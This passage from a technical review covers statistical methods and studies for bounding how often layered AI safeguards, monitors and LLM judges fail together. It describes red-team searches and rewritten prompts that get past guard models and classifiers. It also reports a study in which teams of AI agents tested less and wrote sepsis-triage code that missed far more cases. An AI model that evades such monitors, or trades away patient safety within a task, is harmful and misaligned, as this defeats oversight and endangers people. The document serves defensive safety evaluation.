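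Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed an example in which three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula that matches these rates implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. They found another pattern that matches the same rates exactly, but in which all three succeed together only 33.0% of the time. An analyst who sees only the single and pair rates can't tell the two patterns apart.

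They then simulated tests under both patterns, with 200 repetitions at each sample size, and recorded how often the model's lower bound was valid:

| Tests | True pattern is not Gaussian | True pattern is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The linear-programme certificate, which assumes no dependence model, was valid in every repetition.

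The same mistake would make redundant safeguards look safer than they are. In the non-Gaussian pattern, all three agents fail together 26.5% of the time, while the fitted Gaussian model gives 20.4%.

#### The modellers' reply

The last column of the table shows that when the model has the right shape, its bound is valid about as often as intended at every sample size. The theorem is therefore an objection to wrong models. The simulation used an especially unfavourable one, because Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the pattern with the lowest reliability that the single and pair rates allowed. Since the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, an error one-tenth as large would need roughly 100 times as much data to invalidate the bound as often.

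The modeller can also test for the error by running all three agents on the same tasks, rather than relying on data from pairs. On 500 tasks, the Gaussian model would predict about 196 complete successes, but the non-Gaussian pattern would produce about 165. That difference is about three standard deviations, large enough to show that the model is wrong.

This reply is weaker for a system with only three components than for larger systems, because anyone who has counted the complete successes no longer needs a model to estimate them. A developer with eight layers could fit a model to the failure rates of single layers and pairs, check its predictions against several groups of three, and then use it to estimate how often all eight fail. A good match would make the estimate more credible, although the model could still be wrong about larger groups.

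Bhardwaj and colleagues also report the fitted model's result as a diagnostic, but never as a guarantee. They treat a large gap between this result and the linear-programme bound as a sign that further joint measurements could be worthwhile.

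## The case for testing the whole stack

A developer can avoid assumptions about dependence by running harmful requests through the assembled stack and counting how many produce harmful help. Each one that does is a joint failure, whatever the cause. Testing refusal training and the input classifier together reveals *x*, the number of requests that both miss, which testing either layer alone cannot.

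A whole-stack test also captures what happens when one layer changes the input to another. Multiplication, bounds and assigned levels of dependence leave this out because they treat each layer as making a fixed decision about a request and combine those decisions with AND and OR gates. If one layer does change another's input, the gates no longer describe the system, and even the Fréchet bounds can be wrong.

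### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a stack fails on a fraction *q* of requests, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A statistician who sees no failures rejects every value of *q* for which that probability is below 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Srivastava gives the exact number of clean trials for three of the limits below:

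| Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

Even if a developer knew the three layers' failure rates exactly, the example stack could still fail as often as its output classifier does alone, which is 2% of the time, because the dependence between layers is unknown. About 150 clean trials of the whole stack would therefore establish the same bound as unlimited testing of the separate layers. Supporting the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that comes from multiplying the three rates would take about 30,000 clean trials.

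These figures apply only if no trial fails. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need roughly 47,000 trials to support 1 in 10,000. A stack whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, and one with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Weak stacks take far fewer trials to expose. With the pair rates in the earlier example, all three layers miss the same 0.6% to 1.2% of requests, so a test of 1,000 requests would turn up about 6 to 12 failures.

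Public test suites are too small to support claims of very low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would still pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100.

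### What has to be true of the trials

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets for this kind of test. The test cases must follow the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent, and the tester must be able to recognise every failure. The system must also complete more than 100 tests with no failures.

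Nuclear engineers can come close to meeting these conditions. They put the computerised protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The software restarts from the same state after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and the correct response is always to shut down the reactor.

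An AI system's failure rate in testing depends heavily on who chooses the requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested systems on plain prompts and on the same prompts rewritten to get around safeguards. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the rewritten prompts, although three large systems did slightly better on them.

Recognising failures is hard too, partly because testers don't always decide what they are looking for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers often report attack success rates without saying what the rates are supposed to measure.

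Published counts may not be counts of independent trials either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. Readers cannot put these counts straight into the 3/*n* formula.

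#### How dependent trials weaken a clean record

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how much dependence between trials can matter. This is dependence between successive tests of one system, which is separate from dependence between its layers. In their model, *x* is the failure rate and λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another. The chance of *n* clean tests is

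$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent and this becomes (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs that average ten tests, and 30,000 clean tests provide only about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. Something similar could happen if a developer made 30,000 prompts by rewording a few hundred originals. If λ is 1, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

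Salako and Zhao then considered assessors who give a 5% probability to this kind of clustering and another 5% to its opposite. They calculated the lowest confidence such an assessor could have that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. It fell because a system with independent failures becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows, while one with strongly clustered failures remains almost certain to pass them all. After enough clean tests, an assessor has to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the tester was missing failures.

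The fall to zero depends on the assessor giving no probability to a system that never fails. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, the problem is much smaller for an assessor who thinks the software may be free of faults. That belief is reasonable for some protection software, but hard to defend for a language model's safeguards. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn that the most cautious starting beliefs for one claim may not be the most cautious for another, so an assessor has to repeat the analysis for each claim.

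### What recording each layer's failures adds

A tester who runs the whole stack can usually also log what each layer did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, asked whether such a log allows a stronger claim about the system. They studied a plant protection system with two channels, A and B, either of which can shut the plant down. In a "black-box" assessment, the assessor records only whether the system failed. In a "clear-box" assessment, the assessor records whether both channels, only A, only B, or neither failed on each demand.

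The clear-box assessor starts with beliefs about three numbers, the failure rate of each channel and the rate at which both fail, and updates them together. In one example, the assessor knows that channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B once in 2,000. The joint rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 2,000, with every value equally likely. In 10,000 test demands, A fails 10 times and B fails 5 times. The table gives the joint failure rate, per 10,000 demands, that the assessor is then 95% sure the system doesn't exceed:

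| Joint failures seen | Black box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.85 |

If the log shows no joint failures, it strengthens the claim, because B failed five times and A worked each time. If it shows five joint failures, A failed every time B did, and the black-box result is too optimistic. The difference is clearer in the middle of the range, where the clear-box median is 4.4 per 10,000 and the black-box median is 3.75.

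In the case with no joint failures, independent channels would be expected to fail together only 10 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 times, so seeing none is almost no evidence about whether dependence is negative. Littlewood and colleagues read it as a sign of negative dependence because they expected independent channels to fail together 2.5 times. That figure comes from the assessor's starting belief, under which about half of B's failures would also be failures of A. The absence of joint failures is evidence against that pessimistic belief.

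How much the log helps depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. With a Dirichlet distribution, which statisticians often choose because it keeps the calculation simple, the log doesn't change the conclusion about the system, whatever the channels did. If the assessor instead treats the channels' failure rates as known, a log with no failures in either channel raises the median for the joint rate from 2.5 to 4.2 per 10,000. Because the assessor is certain of the channels' rates, seeing fewer failures than expected suggests that the failures are bunched together on the same demands.

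For the example stack, a simple calculation lowers the upper limit on the miss rate only slightly. Suppose the output classifier misses 20 of 1,000 requests and the other layers catch all 20. The 95% upper limit on the other layers' joint miss rate among such requests is 14%. Multiplying this by the output classifier's 2% miss rate gives 0.28% for the stack, compared with 0.30% from the whole-stack count alone.

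### Combining separate tests of the parts

Sometimes nobody can test the whole system because its parts are never available together. At Sizewell B, for example, the testers had the hardware for only one component. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to bound the system's risk using failure-free tests of its parts, without assuming that the parts fail independently.

If component *i* has failure rate *qᵢ* and passes *nᵢ* tests, the chance of seeing no failures anywhere is at most *e* to the power −(*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …). At 95% confidence, the sum in the brackets can therefore be at most about 3. The worst case for the system is that components fail only together, and only in one of the smallest combinations that causes harm. Every component in that combination then has the same failure rate as the system, so

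$$q_{\text{system}}\le\frac{3}{N_{\min}}$$

*N*ₘᵢₙ is found by adding up the tests of the components in each harmful combination and taking the smallest total. With 1,000 clean tests of each of three different components, the results are:

| Harm requires | *N*ₘᵢₙ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All three to fail | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Any two to fail | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Any one to fail | 1,000 | 0.003 |

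For a redundant system of three components, 3,000 tests divided among the components are as good as 3,000 tests of the whole system. If all three components failed together once in 500 demands, each would fail at least that often in its own tests, so every test that a component passes is evidence against joint failure. But the three sets of tests must be separate random samples. Running the same 1,000 requests through each component counts as only 1,000 tests, because components that always fail together would also pass together.

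The method sometimes gives a lower limit on the probability of system failure for a design that looks worse. If three copies of the same program vote, the limit is 0.001, because testing one copy tests them all. For three different programs, the limit rises to 0.0015, although they may well fail less often.

How tests are divided among components also matters in a mixed system. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system that fails if component 1 fails or if components 2 and 3 fail together. With 3,000 tests divided equally, the limit is 0.003. Giving 1,500 to component 1 and 750 to each of the others lowers it to 0.002. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) continues this work on systems whose parts have unequal roles, where the best division is harder to find.

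AI developers will rarely be able to use the formula, because it applies only to components that pass every test. In a test of a thousand requests, refusal training would miss about 100, the input classifier about 50 and the output classifier about 20. At those failure rates, testing the layers separately can't bring the limit on system risk below 2%. Lowering it further requires data from testing the layers together.

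### When people search for weaknesses

All of these calculations assume that requests arrive at random. But someone who wants harmful help tries one approach after another, keeps what works and may share it. A stack that fails on 1 in 10,000 random requests could then fail on almost every request from people who know one weakness. The 95% limit would still be correct for the population the developer sampled, but the system's users would no longer match that population.

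Security researchers have long looked for a better measure than the number of protections a system's designers added. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* discussed whether security could have measures like those for reliability, which describe how a system behaves in use. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed it, under the same title, with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward.

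In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a complete argument for a hypothetical AI developer, based on the effort needed to evade its safeguards. A red team attacks an assistant protected by refusal training and by input and output classifiers, among other safeguards. The testers try to get it to answer harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a particular route to harm. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

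Testing the whole stack measures the layers together, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the correlation between them. If the layers share a weakness, the testers soon find one method that defeats them all, and the number of fulfilled requests rises quickly. It rises slowly if each layer needs its own method and the methods interfere with each other.

The developer then converts time into risk with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* of them past the safeguards. The probability of success after a given time is related to the probability without safeguards by

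$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and the safeguards add 60 days, so the novice reaches the same 10% only after 90 days. If most people would give up before then, the safeguards prevent much of the harm even though a determined person can defeat them. To estimate the added risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long people are willing to try, multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success, and subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant.

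Testing the whole stack still relies on some assumptions about independence. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer tells the main red team when a ban would have happened, and adds the time a second team needed to get round a ban. Adding the times assumes that finding weaknesses and getting round bans don't make each other easier or harder.

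The model also treats each attempt at misuse as independent, although one published method could help everybody at once. To address this, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, with access to any methods in circulation, and require the developer to correct the deployment within a month if risk is heading above the limit. In their illustrative simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit after the safeguards collapse. They accept that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only days, and they describe the uplift model as a toy with very uncertain inputs.

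Other evaluations measure effort more simply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers who attacked a defended model reported how long they had spent developing each method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a method that works on a chosen share of harmful requests. These figures can fall even if the stack doesn't change, for example when queries get cheaper or somebody publishes a method, so a developer has to keep updating them.

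### A seven-layer stack measured both ways

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared an assembled stack with estimates built from its separate layers. They measured the three quantities described earlier: whether the same harmful goals can be reached past each layer, whether two layers miss the same prompt, and what gets through the assembled stack.

Testing each layer separately does not bound the risk of the whole pipeline. The pipeline may be stronger than the separate results suggest, because a single prompt must get past every layer, or weaker, because some layers change the prompt or the model's behaviour.

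The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. Its seven safeguards were:

- a filter for improbable text
- a statistical check for unusual tokens
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two probes that read the target's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that runs altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority decision

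Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests and an automated search that adapted to each safeguard, and they ran each search three times. They used an automated grader to classify each response as harmful or not.

#### The correlation that exists without any safeguards

Two safeguards may appear to fail together because some requests are easier for the search than others. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly against the undefended model. The phi coefficient between the successes of two runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

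Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, so the safeguards don't fail independently. But the highest value is only 0.026 above the level reached with no safeguards, well within the scatter of that level. Controlling for each request's difficulty on the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation. The experiment therefore can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests.

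In the results for shared prompts, which come from only one of the three rounds, neither the improbable-text filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both simply passed on the target's own response, so they had a phi of 1.000, which could also mislead readers into thinking they had exactly the same blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the undefended model on the same prompts, which exposes layers that do nothing.

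#### Single-layer estimates against the measured residual

The simplest estimate for the assembled stack is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when tested separately. It was too low for the six-layer stack without the guard model, and the product of the failure rates was much lower still:

| Share of harmful requests that succeed | Six layers, no guard model | All seven layers |
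|---|---|---|
| Product of the single rates | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| Requests on which every layer failed separately | 0.473 | 0.017 |
| Assembled stack, measured | 0.573 | 0.023 |
| Best single layer | 0.647 | 0.030 |

The ten-percentage-point gap for six layers is too large to be due to chance. Four two-layer stacks had gaps of about 7 to 9 points in the same direction. With all seven layers, the guard model stopped so much that the comparison can't distinguish the estimates.

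Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between layers, but randomness in the search may explain much of them. A single run succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model. With a phi of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on about 67%. Combining separate runs lowers the estimate by 7 points even with no safeguards present. Whichever explanation is right, the estimate is too optimistic for a developer to rely on.

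The results for harmless requests are better evidence of interaction, because they involve no search. When the layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer, but the assembled stack refused 83. No layer refused any of the extra 23 by itself. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the figures were 90% and 99.5%.

The refusal prompt and the aggregator both changed how the target responded, and together they caused 23 wrongful refusals that neither caused alone. The stack therefore did not behave like an ordinary OR gate, which would refuse exactly the prompts that at least one layer refuses. Nobody could have predicted these 23 refusals from the layers' separate decisions, even with the most cautious assumption about dependence.

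#### How far the results reach

The study used two models of about seven billion parameters, both released in 2023 and far behind current systems. The second, Llama 2, refuses requests much more readily than the first. Without the guard model, its assembled stack let through 6.3% of harmful requests, compared with the 1.3% calculated by combining the layers' separate results. The best layer alone let through 5.3%, so the stack did no better than that layer.

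Llama 2's stack, with all seven layers, had no failures in 300 attempts. The rule of three would put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but it assumes independent attempts, and these were three rounds on the same 100 requests using one search method. Alotaibi and Ahmed report only that the search found nothing within its budget. Their comparisons need safeguards that sometimes fail, so they are least useful for the strong stacks that developers most want to assess.

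A measured residual also depends on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the main search and 19% under a different search with a thirtieth of the budget. The seven-layer residual of 2.3% was measured under the main search and is low almost entirely because of the guard model, so it may greatly understate the residual for other attackers.

The grader's accuracy also affects how many trials a developer needs. On 618 responses, most of them hard to judge, a human reader found 494 harmful. The automated graders flagged 402, including 69% of those the reader found harmful. If a grader missed harmful responses at the same rate on every kind of response, a developer would need about 43,000 clean trials instead of 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

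### How layer data answer the objections

A developer can test a whole redundant stack without running every layer on every request. The stack fails only on requests that every layer misses, so the developer can start with the fastest layer and send on only what it misses. Suppose the stack includes human review and each conversation takes five minutes. Reviewing 30,000 conversations would take 2,500 hours, but if an automatic classifier runs first and misses 2%, reviewers need to read only about 600, which takes 50 hours. The number of joint failures is the same either way. This shortcut fails if the layers change each other's inputs, as some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers did.

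Whole-stack testing is impractical for bounding very rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Data on individual layers can reduce that number if the developer also has grounds for a belief about how the layers' failures depend on each other. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's earlier example, with 10% doubt about that belief, the same target needed about 44,000 trials. But their method limits the *expected* failure rate, which is a weaker claim than a 95% confidence limit, and the result depends on the doubt really being that small.

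Trial results also go out of date when any layer changes, because they came from a different stack. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours, which leaves no time for 30,000 new trials. A log of each layer's decisions can reduce the retesting. With the pair rates in the earlier example, refusal training and the output classifier both miss 14 requests per thousand, or 420 of 30,000. After replacing the input classifier, the developer would need to run the new one on only those 420 stored requests to recount the joint failures. The stored requests become less useful as attackers adapt to the new classifier, and they stop being a fair test if the developer trains on them.

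A whole-stack result also doesn't show which layers block harmful requests. Vicuna's seven-layer stack let through 2.3% of harmful requests, but five of its layers had no measurable effect on the main search when tested alone. If somebody found a way past the guard model, the remaining six layers would let through more than half. The prompt that encourages refusal, one of those five layers, raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%. A developer would need results for each layer to see that this one was a candidate for removal.

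## How often real AI safeguards fail together

For the two classifiers in the example stack, multiplying the failure rates gives a joint rate of 0.1%, and the Fréchet maximum is 2%. Analysts who multiply and analysts who plan for the worst case disagree mainly about where real safeguards fall between such figures. Several recent studies measured joint failures among AI agents, monitors, judges and generated programs, but they used different statistics. Where the data allow, a simple scale makes the results comparable:

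$$\text{position}=\frac{P(\text{both fail})-p_1p_2}{\min(p_1,p_2)-p_1p_2}$$

The position is 0% under independence and 100% in the worst case. It equals phi divided by the highest phi that the two failure rates allow, so it corrects for the limit that unequal rates put on phi. Even at a low position, the product of the failure rates can be badly wrong when failures are rare. At a position of 10%, the two classifiers would fail together on 0.29% of requests, nearly three times the product.

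### Copies of one model and models from different companies

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company, with 6,000 missions in each of these three conditions.

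| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Product | Both fail | Fréchet maximum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 96% |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 94% |
| Model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 84% |

Two copies of one model both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of the 2,418 missions where at least one of them failed. The phi coefficient between their failures was 0.916. If a developer had used the second copy to check the first, the second would have succeeded on only 8% of the missions that the first failed.

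Changing the second model weakened the association between the two agents' failures. The odds ratio was about 784 for the two copies, compared with 132 and 107 for the other two pairs. The association also weakened in two other arrangements of agents. But a weaker association didn't always make the second agent a better check. Of the missions that the first agent failed, the smaller model got only 2.8% right, fewer than the copy did, because it failed half of all missions itself. The other company's model got 12.7% right.

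Before collecting the data, Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would fall further when the second model came from a different company. They report a null result, because the measures of association gave conflicting results in two of the three arrangements and showed no significant change in the third. They tested only one model from the same company and one from another, which is too few to show that the choice of company never matters.

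In the main experiment, the first agent passed its work to the second, so bad handoffs could have caused some of the joint failures, but they can't explain all of them. In the other two arrangements, the agents never saw each other's output, and two copies of the same model still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions that at least one of them failed.

Task difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause. Some missions may be hard for any model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of independently written programs. The experiment also limited every answer to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could make unrelated models fail on the same missions. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a Meta model under the same settings, 1,352 of its 2,000 responses were empty.

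The agents in the main experiment failed far more often than a safeguard should. A smaller test used xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent, which failed only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent also failed all 33. The joint failure rate was therefore at the Fréchet maximum, about 17 times the product of the two agents' failure rates. This test used only the handoff arrangement, so the first agent's errors may have passed to the second.

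### Monitors and the model they protect

Karne studied layers that more closely resemble a safeguard stack. The protected model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Karne gave it 647 harmful requests in three wordings each, sampled eight answers to each wording, and counted a wording as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors screened the same requests: four text classifiers, two probes that read the model's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares those activations with the ones from known harmful prompts. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

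The monitors caught the requests that the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the ones it answered. The published rates are detailed enough to place some pairs on the common scale:

| Pair | Failure rates | Product | Both fail | Fréchet maximum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Llama Guard 3 | 11.0%, 23% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 and Qwen3Guard | 11.0%, 11% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 11.0% | 22% |
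| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 51.5%, 71.2% | 36.6% | 48.3% | 51.5% | 78% |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 51.5%, 44.5% | 22.9% | 31.4% | 44.5% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 44.5%, 75.9% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 5% |

The first two rows cover all 647 requests in the second of the three wordings. The other rows cover 344 requests that the model answered in one wording and refused in another, which is why the monitors' miss rates are so high.

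A pair's position also depends on the mix of requests. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3Guard, it is 22% for requests in one wording and about 54% when all three wordings are pooled, because wording changes the failure rate of both layers. A developer who tests on uniformly worded requests would therefore find less dependence than one whose test requests vary as much as real traffic.

#### Stacking monitors on a fixed budget of false alarms

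Each extra monitor adds false alarms. To compare stacks fairly, Karne also held each pair to a *combined* false-alarm rate of 1%, which meant setting stricter thresholds for both monitors. At that rate, 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent, two missed as many, and four missed fewer.

The excess was small, at most 13%. Only four pairs had a 95% interval for shared misses that lay wholly above the predicted number. One reason is that the monitors missed so many of these 344 requests that the product was already close to the maximum. Another is that the model had answered all of them, so the comparison leaves out the easy requests that both the model and the monitors would catch.

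Stacking monitors helped very little on this budget. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests. Among pairs that flagged a request if either monitor did, the best missed 163. A stack of all seven missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

Correlated failure explains only part of this. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had failed independently at the stricter thresholds, they would still have missed 149 requests together, only slightly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Most of the loss came from splitting the allowed false alarms between two monitors. When each kept its original threshold, the pair missed 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

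Karne also showed that training can reduce the overlap between a monitor's failures and the model's. After fine-tuning on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the held-out requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But its false alarm rate on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

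Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and treat agreement among them as evidence that the verdict is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often such judges are wrong together. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly about 92% of the time on 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases. That is 56% of the way from the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent to the maximum possible rate of 8%.

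Whether the judges came from the same company again made little difference. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download, were less accurate but also less correlated. Five of them averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20. In a larger test, Hossain and colleagues prompted the same five models in two ways each, which gave ten judges with an average correlation ρ of 0.206. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

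$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.206}\approx3.5$$

This formula describes how precisely the ten votes measure an average. It doesn't give the chance that all ten judges are wrong about the same answer, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

The high correlation among frontier judges may partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. When a reference label is wrong, all the judges that pick the better answer are marked wrong together. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured error rate of 8% would still show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they report that test for the ten open-weight judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect on the correlation.

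When one judge was a frontier model and the other was open-weight, their errors were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. At their average error rates, this corresponds to a position of roughly 14%. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

That diversity improved accuracy on only one of the two datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On RewardBench, the mixed group scored 91.5% and the three frontier judges scored 93.3%. The open-weight judges made different mistakes there, but they also made many more.

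### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs, joint failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, but pairs of programs differed sharply. Ron and colleagues could calculate phi for 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a position of 100%. In another 50, phi was zero or negative.

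Using a different coding system helped somewhat. Of the 52 pairs from the same system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs and 12% had a phi of zero or less, compared with 55% and 32% of pairs from different systems. Almost none of these pairs would have a correlation close to the average for the whole group.

Voting also reduced the failure rate, despite the shared failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, the worst program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so a developer could have gained much of the same benefit by finding and removing it.

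Nogueira and colleagues found a less favourable result on their programming problems. In 66% of the program pairs they compared, both programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The share was 72% on edge cases. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, but no combination of models beat the best single model.

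Some model pairs did much better than average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least correlated, achieved 69% of the gain expected under independence when five programs voted. But a diverse pair can still be a poor choice. Even the most reliable pair solved only 97% of the problems, less than the 98% that GPT-OSS solved alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs can share a fault even when their failures overlap little. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall features of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. Such programs can fail on different inputs in one test and on the same inputs in another. Similarly, two safeguards might look nearly independent on a developer's test set and then fail together when the traffic changes.

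The findings from the two lines of research differ on whether models share more failures as they improve. Stronger models had more distinctive failures in the programming tests, but stronger judges shared more of their errors. The programming tests used problems with a single correct output, so wrong labels are less likely to have inflated their results. But most of the models in those tests were small or several generations old, while the judges included current frontier models.

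### When adding checkers weakens each check

All the measurements so far compare layers whose failure rates are fixed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that check less when they work in a team. The researchers asked a single agent, then a team of one manager and eight coders running the same Claude model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

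With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Capability therefore didn't predict which teams would do worse.

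To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed the harm, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the sepsis teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them. Across the five models, differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

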